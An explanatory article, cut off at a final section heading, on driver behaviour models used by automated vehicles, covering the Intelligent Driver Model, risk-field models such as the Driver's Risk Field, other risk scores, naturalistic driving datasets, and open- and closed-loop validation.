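# Driver behaviour models for automated vehicles: risk-field, theory-based and data-driven models and how they are validated

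## What is a driver behaviour model, and why do automated vehicles need one?

A driver behaviour model is a computer model that takes in a traffic situation and predicts what a human driver would do, such as steer, brake, speed up, yield or change lane. Traffic engineers have written such models since about the mid-20th century, mostly to understand traffic jams. Developers of automated vehicles, which steer and brake without a human driver, now use them because their vehicles share the road with people and must allow for what those people will do next.

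A minor crash in California shows why an automated vehicle needs to predict whether other drivers will give way. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars had to get around sandbags on a road in Mountain View while a public bus approached from behind. According to BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus*, the car pulled out at 2 mph in front of the bus, which was doing about 15 mph. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror, expected it to slow or stop, and did not take over. About three seconds later the car touched the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt. Google said the car had also predicted that the bus would yield (AP, 2016). The company then changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to give way.

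Whether the bus driver yields is tactical behaviour, meaning the driver's choice of manoeuvre. If the driver does yield, the automated car also needs to predict operational behaviour, meaning when the driver starts braking, how hard they brake and how much room they leave. Both may depend on what the automated car does, since a car that pulls out briskly puts the bus driver in a different situation from one that creeps out.

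A model of merging has to reproduce who goes first, how that depends on position and speed, how much space is left between the cars, and how often they collide. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) uses recordings of pairs of people in linked driving simulators, who approached a merge point where neither had right of way. Drivers were more likely to go first when they had a larger projected lead at the merge point, but for the same lead, the faster driver was less likely to go first. The gap between the cars at the merge averaged 3.85 m, and just under 3% of the encounters ended in a collision.

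### Four uses, and the accuracy each one needs

Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* that road testing alone would take enormous distances to give statistically meaningful results. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where they model the vehicle under test in great detail and give the cars around it simpler driver models. Popular simulators still move the surrounding traffic by basic rules or by replaying recorded paths, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. A replayed car cannot react, so if the vehicle under test brakes where the recorded car did not, the car behind drives on as recorded.

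Simulated traffic needs a realistic range of behaviour, including bad driving. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) points out that a simulated car that never reacts late or brakes too hard would be safer to follow than a human driver, so a test full of such cars would make the vehicle under test look safer than it is. For plain car-following, Markkula and Dogar suspect that a fairly simple fix would be enough, which is to draw speeds and decelerations from distributions that include the rare extremes, without modelling the details of where drivers look. They expect lane changes and merges to require much more, because simulated drivers would need goals that stay consistent over time and would have to signal their intentions and respond to the signals of others.

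Other driver models run inside the automated vehicle itself. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) describes controllers that use a driver model to predict how a nearby human would respond to each possible action, score the results for safety and comfort, and choose the action with the best score. The model has to predict how one particular driver will respond over the next few seconds to something the automated vehicle has not yet done. A model that gets population averages exactly right, such as the share of bus drivers who yield, may be of little help in predicting what this driver will do. Siebinga and colleagues accept a model that departs noticeably from human behaviour as "good enough" if the controller still operates safely on its predictions, but they want designers to work out the largest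 tolerable error for each controller separately.

Regulators and developers also use driver models as a benchmark for automated vehicles, to judge whether a good human driver would have avoided a particular crash. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, contains such a benchmark. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) presented another, ReD (Reference Driver), which it uses to assess how well its own automated driver avoids crashes. ReD simulates a careful and competent person who revises beliefs as a conflict unfolds and then brakes, swerves or does both. A benchmark model like this must be accurate in the seconds before a possible collision, which are a tiny part of all driving. Its designers must also decide which human to copy, and recordings of driving cannot settle that choice. A model that reacts too slowly would let almost any automated vehicle pass, while one that reacts too quickly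 would set a standard no person could meet.

The remaining use is driving style, since passengers and other road users may find an automated car easier to accept and predict if it drives roughly as people do. The EU-funded i4Driving project set out to build one library of models for driving style, safety baselines and simulated traffic, according to *A model library of driving behaviours*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service. A model used for style only has to stay within the range of behaviour that people are comfortable with, so it should not reproduce the late reactions that make simulated traffic realistic.

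So a model can be accurate for one job and useless for another. Mohammad and colleagues put two general-purpose language models, of the kind behind chatbots, in control of the cars in the merging task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left an average gap of 3.84 m, excluding crashes, which is almost exactly the human figure, but it crashed in about a quarter of its runs. OpenAI's o3 never crashed, but its average gap was 9.28 m. Anyone who looked only at the average gap would choose Gemini, and their simulation would then have many collisions that human drivers do not have. Both models date from 2025 and later ones may well do better, but judging them by a single average would have the same problem.

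### Measuring a situation

Time to collision (TTC) and time headway are two measures of closeness used throughout the field. TTC is the time until impact if neither car changes speed, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed. Time headway is the time the following car needs to cover the gap at its present speed. If a driver is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 60 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, the TTC is 60/5 = 12 seconds and the time headway is 60/20 = 3 seconds.

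Time to collision and time headway can give very different results. If a driver follows 5 m behind another car and both travel at 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the headway is only a quarter of a second. If the car ahead brakes, the driver behind has almost no time to respond. Researchers who search recordings for critical moments usually look for low values of either measure, because a low time to collision indicates a conflict already under way and a low headway indicates a driver who has left no margin.

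### Fitting and testing

Most driver models have parameters, such as a preferred headway, that are set by fitting them to data, which is called calibration. Validation tests the fitted model's predictions, preferably on data not used in the fit. A model with enough parameters can match almost any recording it was calibrated on, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the model.

Driver behaviour models can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers give the model the opening of a recorded scene and compare its prediction of what follows with the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's own actions change what happens next. If a model drifts 20 cm to the left of the path the human took, that counts as a 20 cm error in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the model must also choose its next action from a position the human was never in, and its next error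 adds to the first. Mohammad and colleagues note that models trained open-loop can diverge from realistic behaviour for this reason when they run in a closed-loop simulation. Testing an automated vehicle requires a closed loop because the surrounding traffic has to respond to the vehicle.

The choice of error measure also affects whether a model appears to match human driving. Siebinga and colleagues give the example of a model that steers into a car in the next lane. Its path may be only a short sideways distance from the one the human drove, so the model would count as a good match in a test that used only this distance. They therefore check the tactical behaviour first and look at operational details only where the manoeuvre was right.

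Much of the data for all this is naturalistic driving data, meaning recordings of ordinary driving on public roads. Four collections come up again and again:

- SHRP2 put cameras, radar and other instruments in the cars of volunteers in six US states. TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, a summary from the US Transportation Research Board, gives more than 3,500 drivers, 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, with video of the driver's face and hands.
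- highD consists of drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles from 16.5 hours of video.
- NGSIM is an older American collection from 2005 and 2006, which researchers made with U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* listing sites in and around Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Atlanta. Its cameras stood on tall buildings.
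- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, which automated vehicles recorded in six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, selected them for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns.

Each of these datasets has limitations. SHRP2 drivers knew about the cameras. The highD drivers almost certainly did not notice the drone, but it recorded only in sunny, windless weather, kept a typical vehicle in view for less than 14 seconds, and could not record where anyone was looking. The raw NGSIM tracks contain impossible accelerations and collisions that never happened, as Krajewski and colleagues warn. Because Ettinger and colleagues searched for scenes with interactions, the share of merges in their data is a poor measure of how often people merge.

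### A simple baseline

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is the usual starting point for car-following, and it fits on two lines. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to reproduce motorway jams:

```
acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2 ]
s* = s0 + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))
```

Here v is the driver's speed, v0 the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The parameter a is the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable deceleration, T the preferred time headway and s0 the gap that the driver keeps at a standstill. The quantity `s*` is the gap the driver would like to have at this moment. It grows with speed, and it grows further when the driver is catching up. (The original formula for `s*` has one more term, which Treiber and colleagues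 set to zero.)

The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road, where acceleration is greatest from rest and falls to zero as v approaches v0. The exponent 4 is a compromise between an exponent of 1, which would make the acceleration fall steadily from the start, and a very large one, which would keep it constant until the desired speed and then cut it off. The last term represents braking, which becomes strong when the actual gap falls below the desired one.

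Suppose the same driver is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s, with v0 = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s². The desired gap is 2 + 30 + 100/2.45, or about 72.8 m. The speed term is (20/30)^4 ≈ 0.198 and the gap term is (72.8/60)^2 ≈ 1.473, so the acceleration is 1 − 0.198 − 1.473 ≈ −0.67 m/s². The modelled driver therefore brakes gently while the time to collision is still 12 seconds. If the car ahead were also travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap would shrink to 32 m and the modelled driver would accelerate at about 0.52 m/s².

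If a car merges only 30 m ahead, again 5 m/s slower, the formula gives about −5.1 m/s². This is hard braking, more than three times the "comfortable" value. Yet a steady deceleration of 0.42 m/s² would avoid contact, as long as the car ahead held its speed. Many people would presumably ease off and let the gap grow back. The IDM has no mechanism for allowing a short gap for a few seconds, and merging traffic often produces short gaps.

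That is less of a failure than it looks, because the model was meant to describe whole streams of traffic. Treiber and colleagues related its parameters to the flow and stability of traffic and compared the results with one-minute averages from detectors on German motorways. By varying only T, they reproduced, at least qualitatively, the different kinds of jam they had observed. Their value for a, 0.73 m/s², means that a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h, which is far longer than most cars need but reasonable for everyday driving. None of this tests whether individual drivers behave as the equation predicts, and Rahmani and colleagues judge that the IDM captures such aggregate patterns but does poorly at representing the variety of individual drivers.

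The model leaves out several things, including perception and attention. The modelled driver always has the exact gap and closing speed and responds without delay, whereas a person has to judge both by eye. The modelled driver also never looks at a phone. Treiber and colleagues count the model's freedom from accidents as an advantage, but it makes the model a poor source of the late reactions that safety tests need.

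The IDM also covers only one lane and has no steering. To model a complete driver, developers add separate parts, such as a steering model that aims at two points on the road ahead and a rule for deciding when a lane change is safe. Even then, curves get little attention. *Driver models and risk functions on safety and sustainability* (Hogema, Carsten and colleagues, 2017) found that traffic simulations typically ignored curves, and that one of the most sophisticated models of rural driving treated a curve only as something that lowers the desired speed.

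The IDM would not have helped predict what the bus in Mountain View would do, because the only other road user it includes is the car directly ahead in the same lane. Until Google's car counted as that car, the model would have had the bus drive on as if Google's car were not there. It does not represent the decision whether to let another vehicle in. Designers of interaction-aware controllers have nevertheless used the IDM to predict how human drivers will respond, and in 2021 Siebinga and colleagues knew of no study that had validated it on naturalistic data for that purpose.

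### Three families of richer models

Researchers have tried to supply what the IDM lacks in different ways. Risk-field models assign a risk value to each point in the space around the car and choose steering and speed based on the summed risk. The best-known example is the Driver's Risk Field (DRF), which Kolekar and colleagues published in 2020. Theory-based models, such as ReD, start from an account of how people perceive, decide and act. Data-driven models use machine learning on recordings of driving.

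| Family | What it assumes | What researchers fit | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-field models | Drivers act to keep a perceived risk low or below a tolerable level | The shape of the field, the weight of each hazard, the tolerable level | Steering and speed |
| Theory-based models | A stated mechanism of perception and decision produces the behaviour | A few quantities with a psychological meaning, such as a response threshold | When a driver reacts, and often how |
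| Data-driven models | Patterns in recorded driving carry over to new situations | The internal weights of a learned model, often very many | Future paths or the next action, for one road user or several |

Mohammad and colleagues describe the trade-off between the extremes. Models that spell out a mechanism can be inspected but need a lot of rework for each new kind of scenario, while learned models cover many scenarios but are hard to interpret. Markkula and Dogar caution that training a model to imitate driving does not show which aspects of the behaviour matter most for a safe interaction. They say that nobody can tell whether the model is fit for its purpose until those aspects are known.

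The borders between the families are not sharp. Many models of all three kinds rely on a cost function, a formula that scores each situation or action and that the modelled driver tries to keep low. A researcher can write such a formula by hand, learn it from data, or do some of each. The model that Siebinga and colleagues examined is of the mixed sort. It uses a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed:

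```
R = θ1·φ1 + θ2·φ2 + θ3·φ3 + θ4·φ4
```

Its designers wrote the four features φ by hand: keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. An algorithm then infers each driver's weights θ from recordings of their driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The collision feature is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the other car, much like the hazard in a risk-field model, but the data determine how strongly the modelled driver avoids it.

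## How does a risk-field model turn perceived danger into steering and speed?

A risk-field model needs a way to score the danger a driver perceives and a rule that turns the score into steering and speed. Psychologists had ideas about both long before anyone programmed them, but they disagreed about the rule. Some thought drivers hold perceived danger steady, while others thought drivers ignore it until it gets too high.

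### From safe travel to a risk threshold

In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) proposed that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", made up of all the paths the car can take unimpeded. Within it lies the minimum stopping zone, the stretch of road the car needs to stop. Driving begins to feel dangerous when the zone is nearly as large as the field. Gibson and Crooks thought that drivers keep the ratio between the two constant, so better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. If new brakes cut the stopping distance from 40 m to 30 m, a driver who used to want 80 m of clear road would soon accept 60 m.

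In Wilde's theory (1982), drivers keep perceived risk constant, and in Fuller's (2005), they keep the difficulty of the driving task constant. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) object that neither theory specifies its mechanism well enough to build or test. They also object that real drivers satisfice, wandering within their lane and correcting only when they get too near the edge. A driver with a constant target could not do this, because perceived risk nearly always differs a little from the target and the driver would keep correcting it. Kolekar and colleagues conclude that such a model must follow a reference path such as the lane centre. This goes slightly too far, because the modelled driver could also restore the target by changing speed, but it would still never stop correcting.

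Näätänen and Summala had instead proposed in 1976 that drivers act only when perceived risk rises above a personal threshold. Suppose the risk is 2 at the lane centre, 6 at half a metre to the side and 12 at one metre. A driver with a target risk of 2 steers back from half a metre, while a driver with a threshold of 10 corrects only when nearly a metre off centre. Näätänen and Summala also defined perceived risk as the driver's subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. The Driver's Risk Field (DRF) supplies the probability.

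### The shape of the field

The DRF represents the driver's belief about where the car may be in the next few seconds, given that people see and steer imprecisely. *Driver's risk field* (Kolekar, 2021) describes the simulator experiment behind its shape. Eight people drove along a straight road at a fixed speed while identical obstacles suddenly appeared ahead, 308 times for each driver, in 77 positions. The drivers gave a number for how much steering they felt they needed, and Kolekar also recorded how far they turned the wheel. Both responses were smaller for obstacles farther ahead, and they decreased roughly as a bell curve for obstacles farther to the side. All eight drivers responded to obstacles placed beyond the width of the car.

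Because the obstacles were identical, Kolekar attributed the differences in drivers' responses to where they thought the car might go. But an obstacle straight ahead at 25 m needs more steering than one at 100 m, wherever the driver thinks the car might go. The measured field may therefore partly reflect how hard each obstacle was to avoid.

The 2020 model turns the measured shape into a formula that moves with the car. It first assumes that the driver holds the steering angle δ constant, so that the car follows a circle of radius R. It then lays a ridge along this path:

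```
R = L / tan(δ)
z = a · exp( −d² / (2σ²) )
a = p · (s − v·t_la)²
σ = (m + k·|δ|) · s + c
```

L is the wheelbase, z the value of the field at a point, s the distance along the path and d the sideways distance from it. The ridge has height a and a Gaussian (bell-curve) cross-section of width σ. The speed is v, and t_la is the look-ahead time. The parameters come from one volunteer's driving, which gave a look-ahead time of 3.5 seconds.

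The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at a distance of v·t_la. The formula applies only up to that distance, because the parabola would rise again beyond it. At 10 m/s the field is 35 m long. With the volunteer's value of 0.0064 for p, its height is 0.0064 × 35² = 7.84 at the car and a quarter of that, 1.96, halfway along, at 17.5 m. At 20 m/s the field is 70 m long and its height at the car is 31.4. Its height at 17.5 m is 17.6, nine times the height there at 10 m/s.

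These heights all exceed one, so they cannot be probabilities. In practice the field is a set of relative weights, although Kolekar and colleagues describe it as a belief about probability.

The field's width, σ, starts at c, a quarter of the car's width, so that two standard deviations on either side span the car. On a straight road it hardly changes: with m = 0.001, σ grows from 0.5 m at the car to 0.57 m at a distance of 70 m. Steering widens the field, because people's steering becomes more variable the further they turn the wheel. The parameter k sets how much it widens, with separate values for the inside and outside of the bend. The volunteer's values were 0 for the inside and 1.38 for the outside, so steering widens only the outer half of the field.

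In this example, δ is measured at the front wheels in radians. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m in a bend of 100 m radius, the inner width is 0.52 m and the outer width is 1.17 m at 17.5 m along the path. In a gentler bend of 400 m radius, the outer width at the same distance is 0.68 m.

These formulas are simpler than the experimental results. In the experiment, the response fell with distance as a power law, and for most drivers the field had an hourglass shape, wide near the car as well as far away. Kolekar suspected that the wide near end came from startled drivers swerving before they had taken in where the obstacle was. The DRF is a formula with six parameters, although Rahmani and colleagues call it a learned field. It depends on the driver's own speed and steering, not on anything in the surroundings.

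### One number for the whole scene

The model represents the surroundings as a cost map, a grid in which each cell has a penalty for being there. Kolekar and colleagues set the penalty to 0 in the driver's own lane and 500 everywhere beyond the lane boundary. Fitting the model to the volunteer's driving gave 2,500 for a car and 3.5 for an empty overtaking lane. They assumed that an oncoming lane is four times as dangerous as an overtaking lane, so they set its penalty to 14.

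The model multiplies the field by the cost in every cell and adds up the results. A cell where the field is 0.2 adds 500 to the total if it contains part of a car, 100 if it is roadside and 0.7 if it is in the overtaking lane. The total is the perceived risk, C, which has no unit and depends on the grid, since a finer grid has more cells to add up. The volunteer's threshold for normal driving, 3,000, can therefore be interpreted only with the grid and costs used to calculate it.

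C rises steeply with speed. Next to a hazard that runs along the whole road, such as the verge, doubling the speed makes the field twice as long and four times as high. On a straight road, C therefore grows about eightfold, so a modelled driver who slows down a little lowers the risk considerably.

### From risk to steering and speed

At each time step, the controller compares C with the threshold and the car's speed with the driver's desired speed, the speed they would choose on an open road. The volunteer's desired speed was 21.6 m/s (78 km/h) in normal driving.

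| Risk | Speed | Steering | Change of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | Below desired | Stay parallel to the road | Accelerate |
| Above threshold, steering alone can cure it | Below desired | Just enough to return to the threshold | Accelerate |
| Above threshold, steering alone cannot cure it | Below desired | The angle with the lowest risk | Slow down |
| Below threshold | Above desired | Stay parallel to the road | Slow to the desired speed |
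| Above threshold | Above desired | The angle with the lowest risk | Slow down for both reasons |

Kolekar and colleagues combined the threshold theory with a separate rule that lines the car up with the road's direction but does not pull it to the centre of the lane. They added this rule because a pure threshold controller corrects only when the car nears an edge of the lane, so the car keeps drifting from one edge to the other.

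The second row shows the satisficing step. The controller searches for the steering angle with the lowest risk, but if that angle would bring C below the threshold, it picks a milder one that only just returns C to the threshold. Always using the lowest-risk angle would take the car to the lane centre every time, as if the modelled driver were steering towards a constant target. A driver assistance system that nudges the steering wheel towards the lane centre will likewise work against a driver who is comfortable 30 cm to the left of it.

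Published descriptions of the third row differ. In the article's text, the controller slows in proportion to the difference between the lowest risk that steering can reach and the present risk. The flowchart in Kolekar's thesis instead uses the difference between the threshold and the present risk. Suppose a driver is centred between two rows of parked cars, with a risk of 4,000 and a threshold of 3,000. No steering angle lowers the risk, so the rule in the text gives no braking, while the rule in the flowchart reduces speed by 0.15 m/s at every time step. Kolekar and colleagues report that their model slows down in this situation, so the flowchart is probably the version to use.

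To imitate a sportier driver, they raised the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200, raised the desired speed to 26 m/s, and made the acceleration more aggressive. They did not change the risk field, because they assumed that someone told to drive faster perceives the same danger but tolerates more of it.

### Which feature produces which behaviour

A car slows down on a narrow road, even one wide enough for it, because the risk field is wider than the car. The edges of the field extend past the lane boundary, where each cell has a weight of 500, and a lower speed reduces this overlap. On a straight road, the overlap comes almost entirely from the tails of the bell curve, because the volunteer's field widens very little with distance.

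The model also keeps a nearly constant time headway when it follows another car, because the field lengthens with speed. The field's height at any point depends only on the distance from its far tip, so the car ahead can overlap the field by about the same number of metres at any speed before C reaches the threshold. If that overlap were 8 m, the gap would be 3.5·v − 8 metres and the headway 3.5 − 8/v seconds, or 2.86 seconds at 12.5 m/s and 2.97 seconds at 15 m/s.

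In bends, the field widens with the steering angle, so a tight bend produces more risk than a gentle one at the same speed, and the modelled driver takes it more slowly. The driver also cuts corners, because the field widens more towards the outside of the bend and extends past the outer edge, and the easiest way to reduce that risk is to move inwards. If k, which sets how much the field widens on each side, were equal on both sides, the car would keep to the middle, and if the inner value were larger, it would run wide.

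The DRF also cannot reproduce behaviour that depends directly on another vehicle's speed. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) points out that the DRF does not take this speed into account. In the earlier car-following example, the IDM brakes behind the slower car and accelerates behind the one at matching speed. The DRF gives the same risk in both cases, and would give the same risk for a parked car. Closing speed affects the risk only indirectly, as the car ahead moves deeper into the field over the following steps.

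After overtaking, the model does not move back fully into its own lane, because it assigns almost no cost to an empty lane. It would speed up at a junction, where the extra tarmac lowers the calculated risk, although people slow down there in case of crossing traffic. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding "tactical" costs for junctions and traffic lights. That would work, but each traffic rule would need its own cost, and the main attraction of the DRF was that one principle would cover many situations.

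The original DRF simulations included moving cars, although *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, a paper on adaptive driving, describes the DRF as limited to static scenes without other road users. The simulated cars held a constant speed and never reacted. For the bus driver in Mountain View, the field at 15 mph would reach about 23 m ahead, and Google's car would add to the perceived risk only once part of it was inside the field. That risk would be the same whether or not the bus driver expected the car to wait.

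Later models of merging add expectations about other drivers. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* gives each of two drivers a belief about what the other will do and a risk threshold, which can be changed to make the driver more aggressive or more conservative. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* builds on the same framework, in which drivers replan in response to perceived risk, and links this mechanism to the work of Kolekar and colleagues.

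### Fields that hazards emit

The DRF belongs to the driver and objects only have costs, whereas in most other risk-field models the hazards have fields. In Wang and colleagues' driving safety field, as Rahmani and colleagues describe it, every obstacle and road element has a repulsive potential that fades with distance and depends on relative motion. The modelled driver chooses the path with the least total exposure. This resembles the artificial potential fields used in automated driving, which push a vehicle away from obstacles much as two positive charges repel each other.

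He and colleagues give a formula of this kind for a stationary object, as part of a model that adapts an earlier estimate of collision risk to what drivers perceive:

```
risk = 0.5 · k · M · Δv² · max( e^(−r/D), 0.001 )
```

M is the mass of the driver's car, Δv is its speed relative to the object, and r is the distance between them. D sets how quickly the field fades with distance and can differ between drivers, and k is 1 for an object that cannot move. The first part of the formula is the crash energy, and the exponential represents the probability of a crash. A 1,500 kg car approaching a wall at 20 m/s has 300 kJ of crash energy. If D is 10 m, the risk is about 41 kJ at 20 m from the wall and 5.5 kJ at 40 m. For moving vehicles, the model multiplies crash energy by the probability that the two vehicles will overlap within three seconds, allowing for unexpected acceleration by the other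 vehicle.

This model includes relative speed from the start, which is an advantage over the DRF. But its formula for stationary objects has no steering term, so it cannot make a driver more cautious in a tight bend to allow for less precise steering. Kolekar and colleagues say that robotics methods that track uncertainty about a vehicle's future position seldom widen that uncertainty with steering or make it lopsided, so they do not reproduce the way drivers cut corners in bends. They usually do allow for uncertainty about where obstacles will go, though, which the DRF leaves out.

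A modelled driver that minimises exposure also no longer satisfices, because it always heads for the lowest point of the field. But the control rule can be chosen separately from the field, so a designer could put a threshold on a field that hazards emit.

Designers can also derive the field's shape from data. Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, inferred the field most likely to explain how people drove in a simulator, though their model poorly predicted when drivers accelerate or brake.

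### Risk as the difficulty of avoiding a collision

He and colleagues also propose a risk score without a field, called potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD). It is based on a later version of Fuller's theory, in which drivers keep the feeling of risk within a preferred range and the difficulty of the task indicates how risky it feels. PCAD measures difficulty as the smallest change in velocity, in any direction, that would take the car off a collision course.

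PCAD treats another vehicle as a threat if it gets closer while staying in the same direction as seen from the driver's own car. Any velocity that avoids this is safe, and the difficulty score is the smallest change in velocity needed to reach a safe one. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a driver doing 60 km/h is 50 m behind a car doing 30 km/h. Slowing to match it would take a change of 8.3 m/s. If both cars are 1.8 m wide and directly in line, the driver could instead move 1.8 m sideways in the 6 seconds before a collision, which takes a sideways speed of only about 0.3 m/s. The difficulty score is therefore about 0.3 m/s, and at a distance of 10 m it would be about 1.5 m/s. For a car straight ahead, the score is roughly the width of the car divided by the time to collision. It doesn't account for whether there is any road to swerve onto.

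If the score used only actual velocities, a driver following closely at a matching speed would score zero. PCAD instead uses perceived velocities, which add an allowance for each car's current acceleration and an "imaginary" velocity towards the other car. The imaginary velocity represents the possibility that one driver brakes suddenly or the other controls their car imprecisely. PCAD then multiplies the result by a weight that rises with the driver's own speed, because faster crashes are worse.

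PCAD, which He and colleagues developed for people supervising a partly automated car, scores how risky a situation feels. It contains no rule for steering or braking, so a developer who wanted a driver model would have to add a controller, perhaps with a threshold like the DRF's.

### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses risk to control or inform automated vehicles, with less attention to why people drive as they do. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning*, use a field that varies over space and time to plan paths through weaving sections, where joining and leaving traffic cross. *STRAP* (2025) presents a method for predicting vehicles' paths and argues that prediction methods make too little use of risk fields, especially in dangerous situations. It also describes a design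 by Zuo and colleagues from the same year that combines two fields, one for a human-like sense of closeness and one for imminent collisions. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) focuses more on human perception, using a neural network to infer how perceived risk changes over time from many single ratings.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as the expected severity of a collision. A 10% chance of a crash with severity 5 and a 2% chance of one with severity 40 would together give a risk of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Their method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives each pair of circles its own severity, so a front-to-side crash can have a higher severity than a front-to-rear one. The circles are deliberately slightly too large so that the method never underestimates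 the chance of a collision.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise risk formulas whose parameters are fitted to data, because such formulas may mishandle uncertainty or fail outside that data. The same criticism applies to the DRF, whose "probabilities" can exceed one. This matters for a planner that has to keep collisions below a stated rate, because it needs real probabilities. It may matter less for a model of a human driver, since drivers can misjudge risk and the model may need to reproduce their mistakes.

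The DRF and PCAD both score danger from one driver's point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes an automated vehicle also account for the risk that each other road user would perceive. In its simulations, the vehicle took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%.

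## How well do risk-field models match what drivers do and feel?

A risk-field model could match drivers in three ways: its risk score could rise and fall with the danger they feel, its controller could drive as people do on average, or it could predict what a particular driver will do in the next few seconds. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. The controller might imitate average driving even if the score did not match the danger drivers feel, and a score that matched their feelings perfectly would still predict their steering badly if they also steered for other reasons, such as comfort or haste.

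### Average behaviour in seven scenarios

Kolekar and colleagues began their 2020 test of the DRF with one driver, a 25-year-old man who drove a simulator track ten times as he normally would and ten times after being told to drive faster. They fitted the model's parameters to his driving on one part of the track. Over the whole track, the modelled car's speed and lane position stayed mostly within the spread of his own runs, which they treated as a minimum requirement. They then compared the model with published studies of other drivers in seven scenarios, using two measures in each.

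| Scenario | What they simulated | Trend in the published studies and in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Curve radius | Bends of 100 to 400 m radius | In gentler bends, drivers cut the corner less and go faster |
| Lane width | Lanes of 2.5 to 4 m | In wider lanes, drivers wander more and go faster |
| Obstacles | A parked car jutting 0.9 or 1.4 m into the lane | Drivers move away from it and slow down |
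| Roadside objects | A 200 m row of parked cars beside the lane, on one side or both | Drivers move away from a hazard on one side and slow down for hazards on both |
| Car following | A car ahead at 12.5 or 15 m/s | Headway hardly changes with speed, and drivers brake harder when they approach faster |
| Overtaking | A slower car at 7.5 or 10 m/s | When the slower car is faster, drivers start at a higher TTC and need more distance |
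| Oncoming traffic | Cars at 5 m/s on a road with 2 m lanes | Drivers move away from the oncoming car and, in some studies, slow down |

The only doubtful match is in the last row, where the model slowed down for oncoming cars but one of the two road studies found no significant change in speed.

Kolekar and colleagues say they compared only trends, not how steering, speed and lane position changed over time. A matching trend is much weaker evidence than a matching trajectory. If people take a bend with a 100 m radius at 50 km/h and one with a 400 m radius at 80 km/h, a model that takes them at 20 and 25 km/h has the right trend, and so does one that takes them at 70 and 110 km/h, but neither is accurate enough for a traffic simulation. Some of the trends are also easy to reproduce, since any model that avoids collisions will move away from a car that juts into its lane. Corner cutting also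 depends on how the model was fitted, because the field's lopsided widening in bends came from the volunteer's driving.

Still, one formula with one set of parameters got the direction right on almost all of the 14 measures, even though it was fitted to data from only part of the track. The IDM could not simulate most of these scenarios because it does not model steering. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a single principle can produce the right kinds of adjustment, but it provides very little evidence about their size.

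Kolekar and colleagues did compare magnitudes in car following, where the model kept longer headways than the average driver. They list several other failures, most of which result from what the risk score leaves out.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Headways are too long | The parameter values from the fit | Other values; the "sporty" settings gave shorter headways |
| The car does not fully return to its lane after overtaking | The controller stops correcting once risk is below the threshold | An extra "tactical" cost for staying in the other lane |
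| The car would speed up at an intersection | The extra tarmac lowers the score | A tactical cost for the intersection |
| The model ignores uncertainty about other vehicles' motion | The field covers only the driver's own imprecision | Add this uncertainty to the cost map |
| The model cannot react to a car behind | The field extends only forwards | A field on all four sides |

Later designs adopt the last two remedies. *EDRF* (2024) predicts several possible paths for a vehicle, such as staying in its lane or changing lane, and sums their risk distributions, weighted by each path's probability. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) extends the DRF to a full circle around the car and uses the total as a score to pick out the riskiest moments in recorded traffic. This makes sense only if the score tracks danger, but the 2020 comparison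 tested only the modelled car's behaviour.

### Does the score match felt risk?

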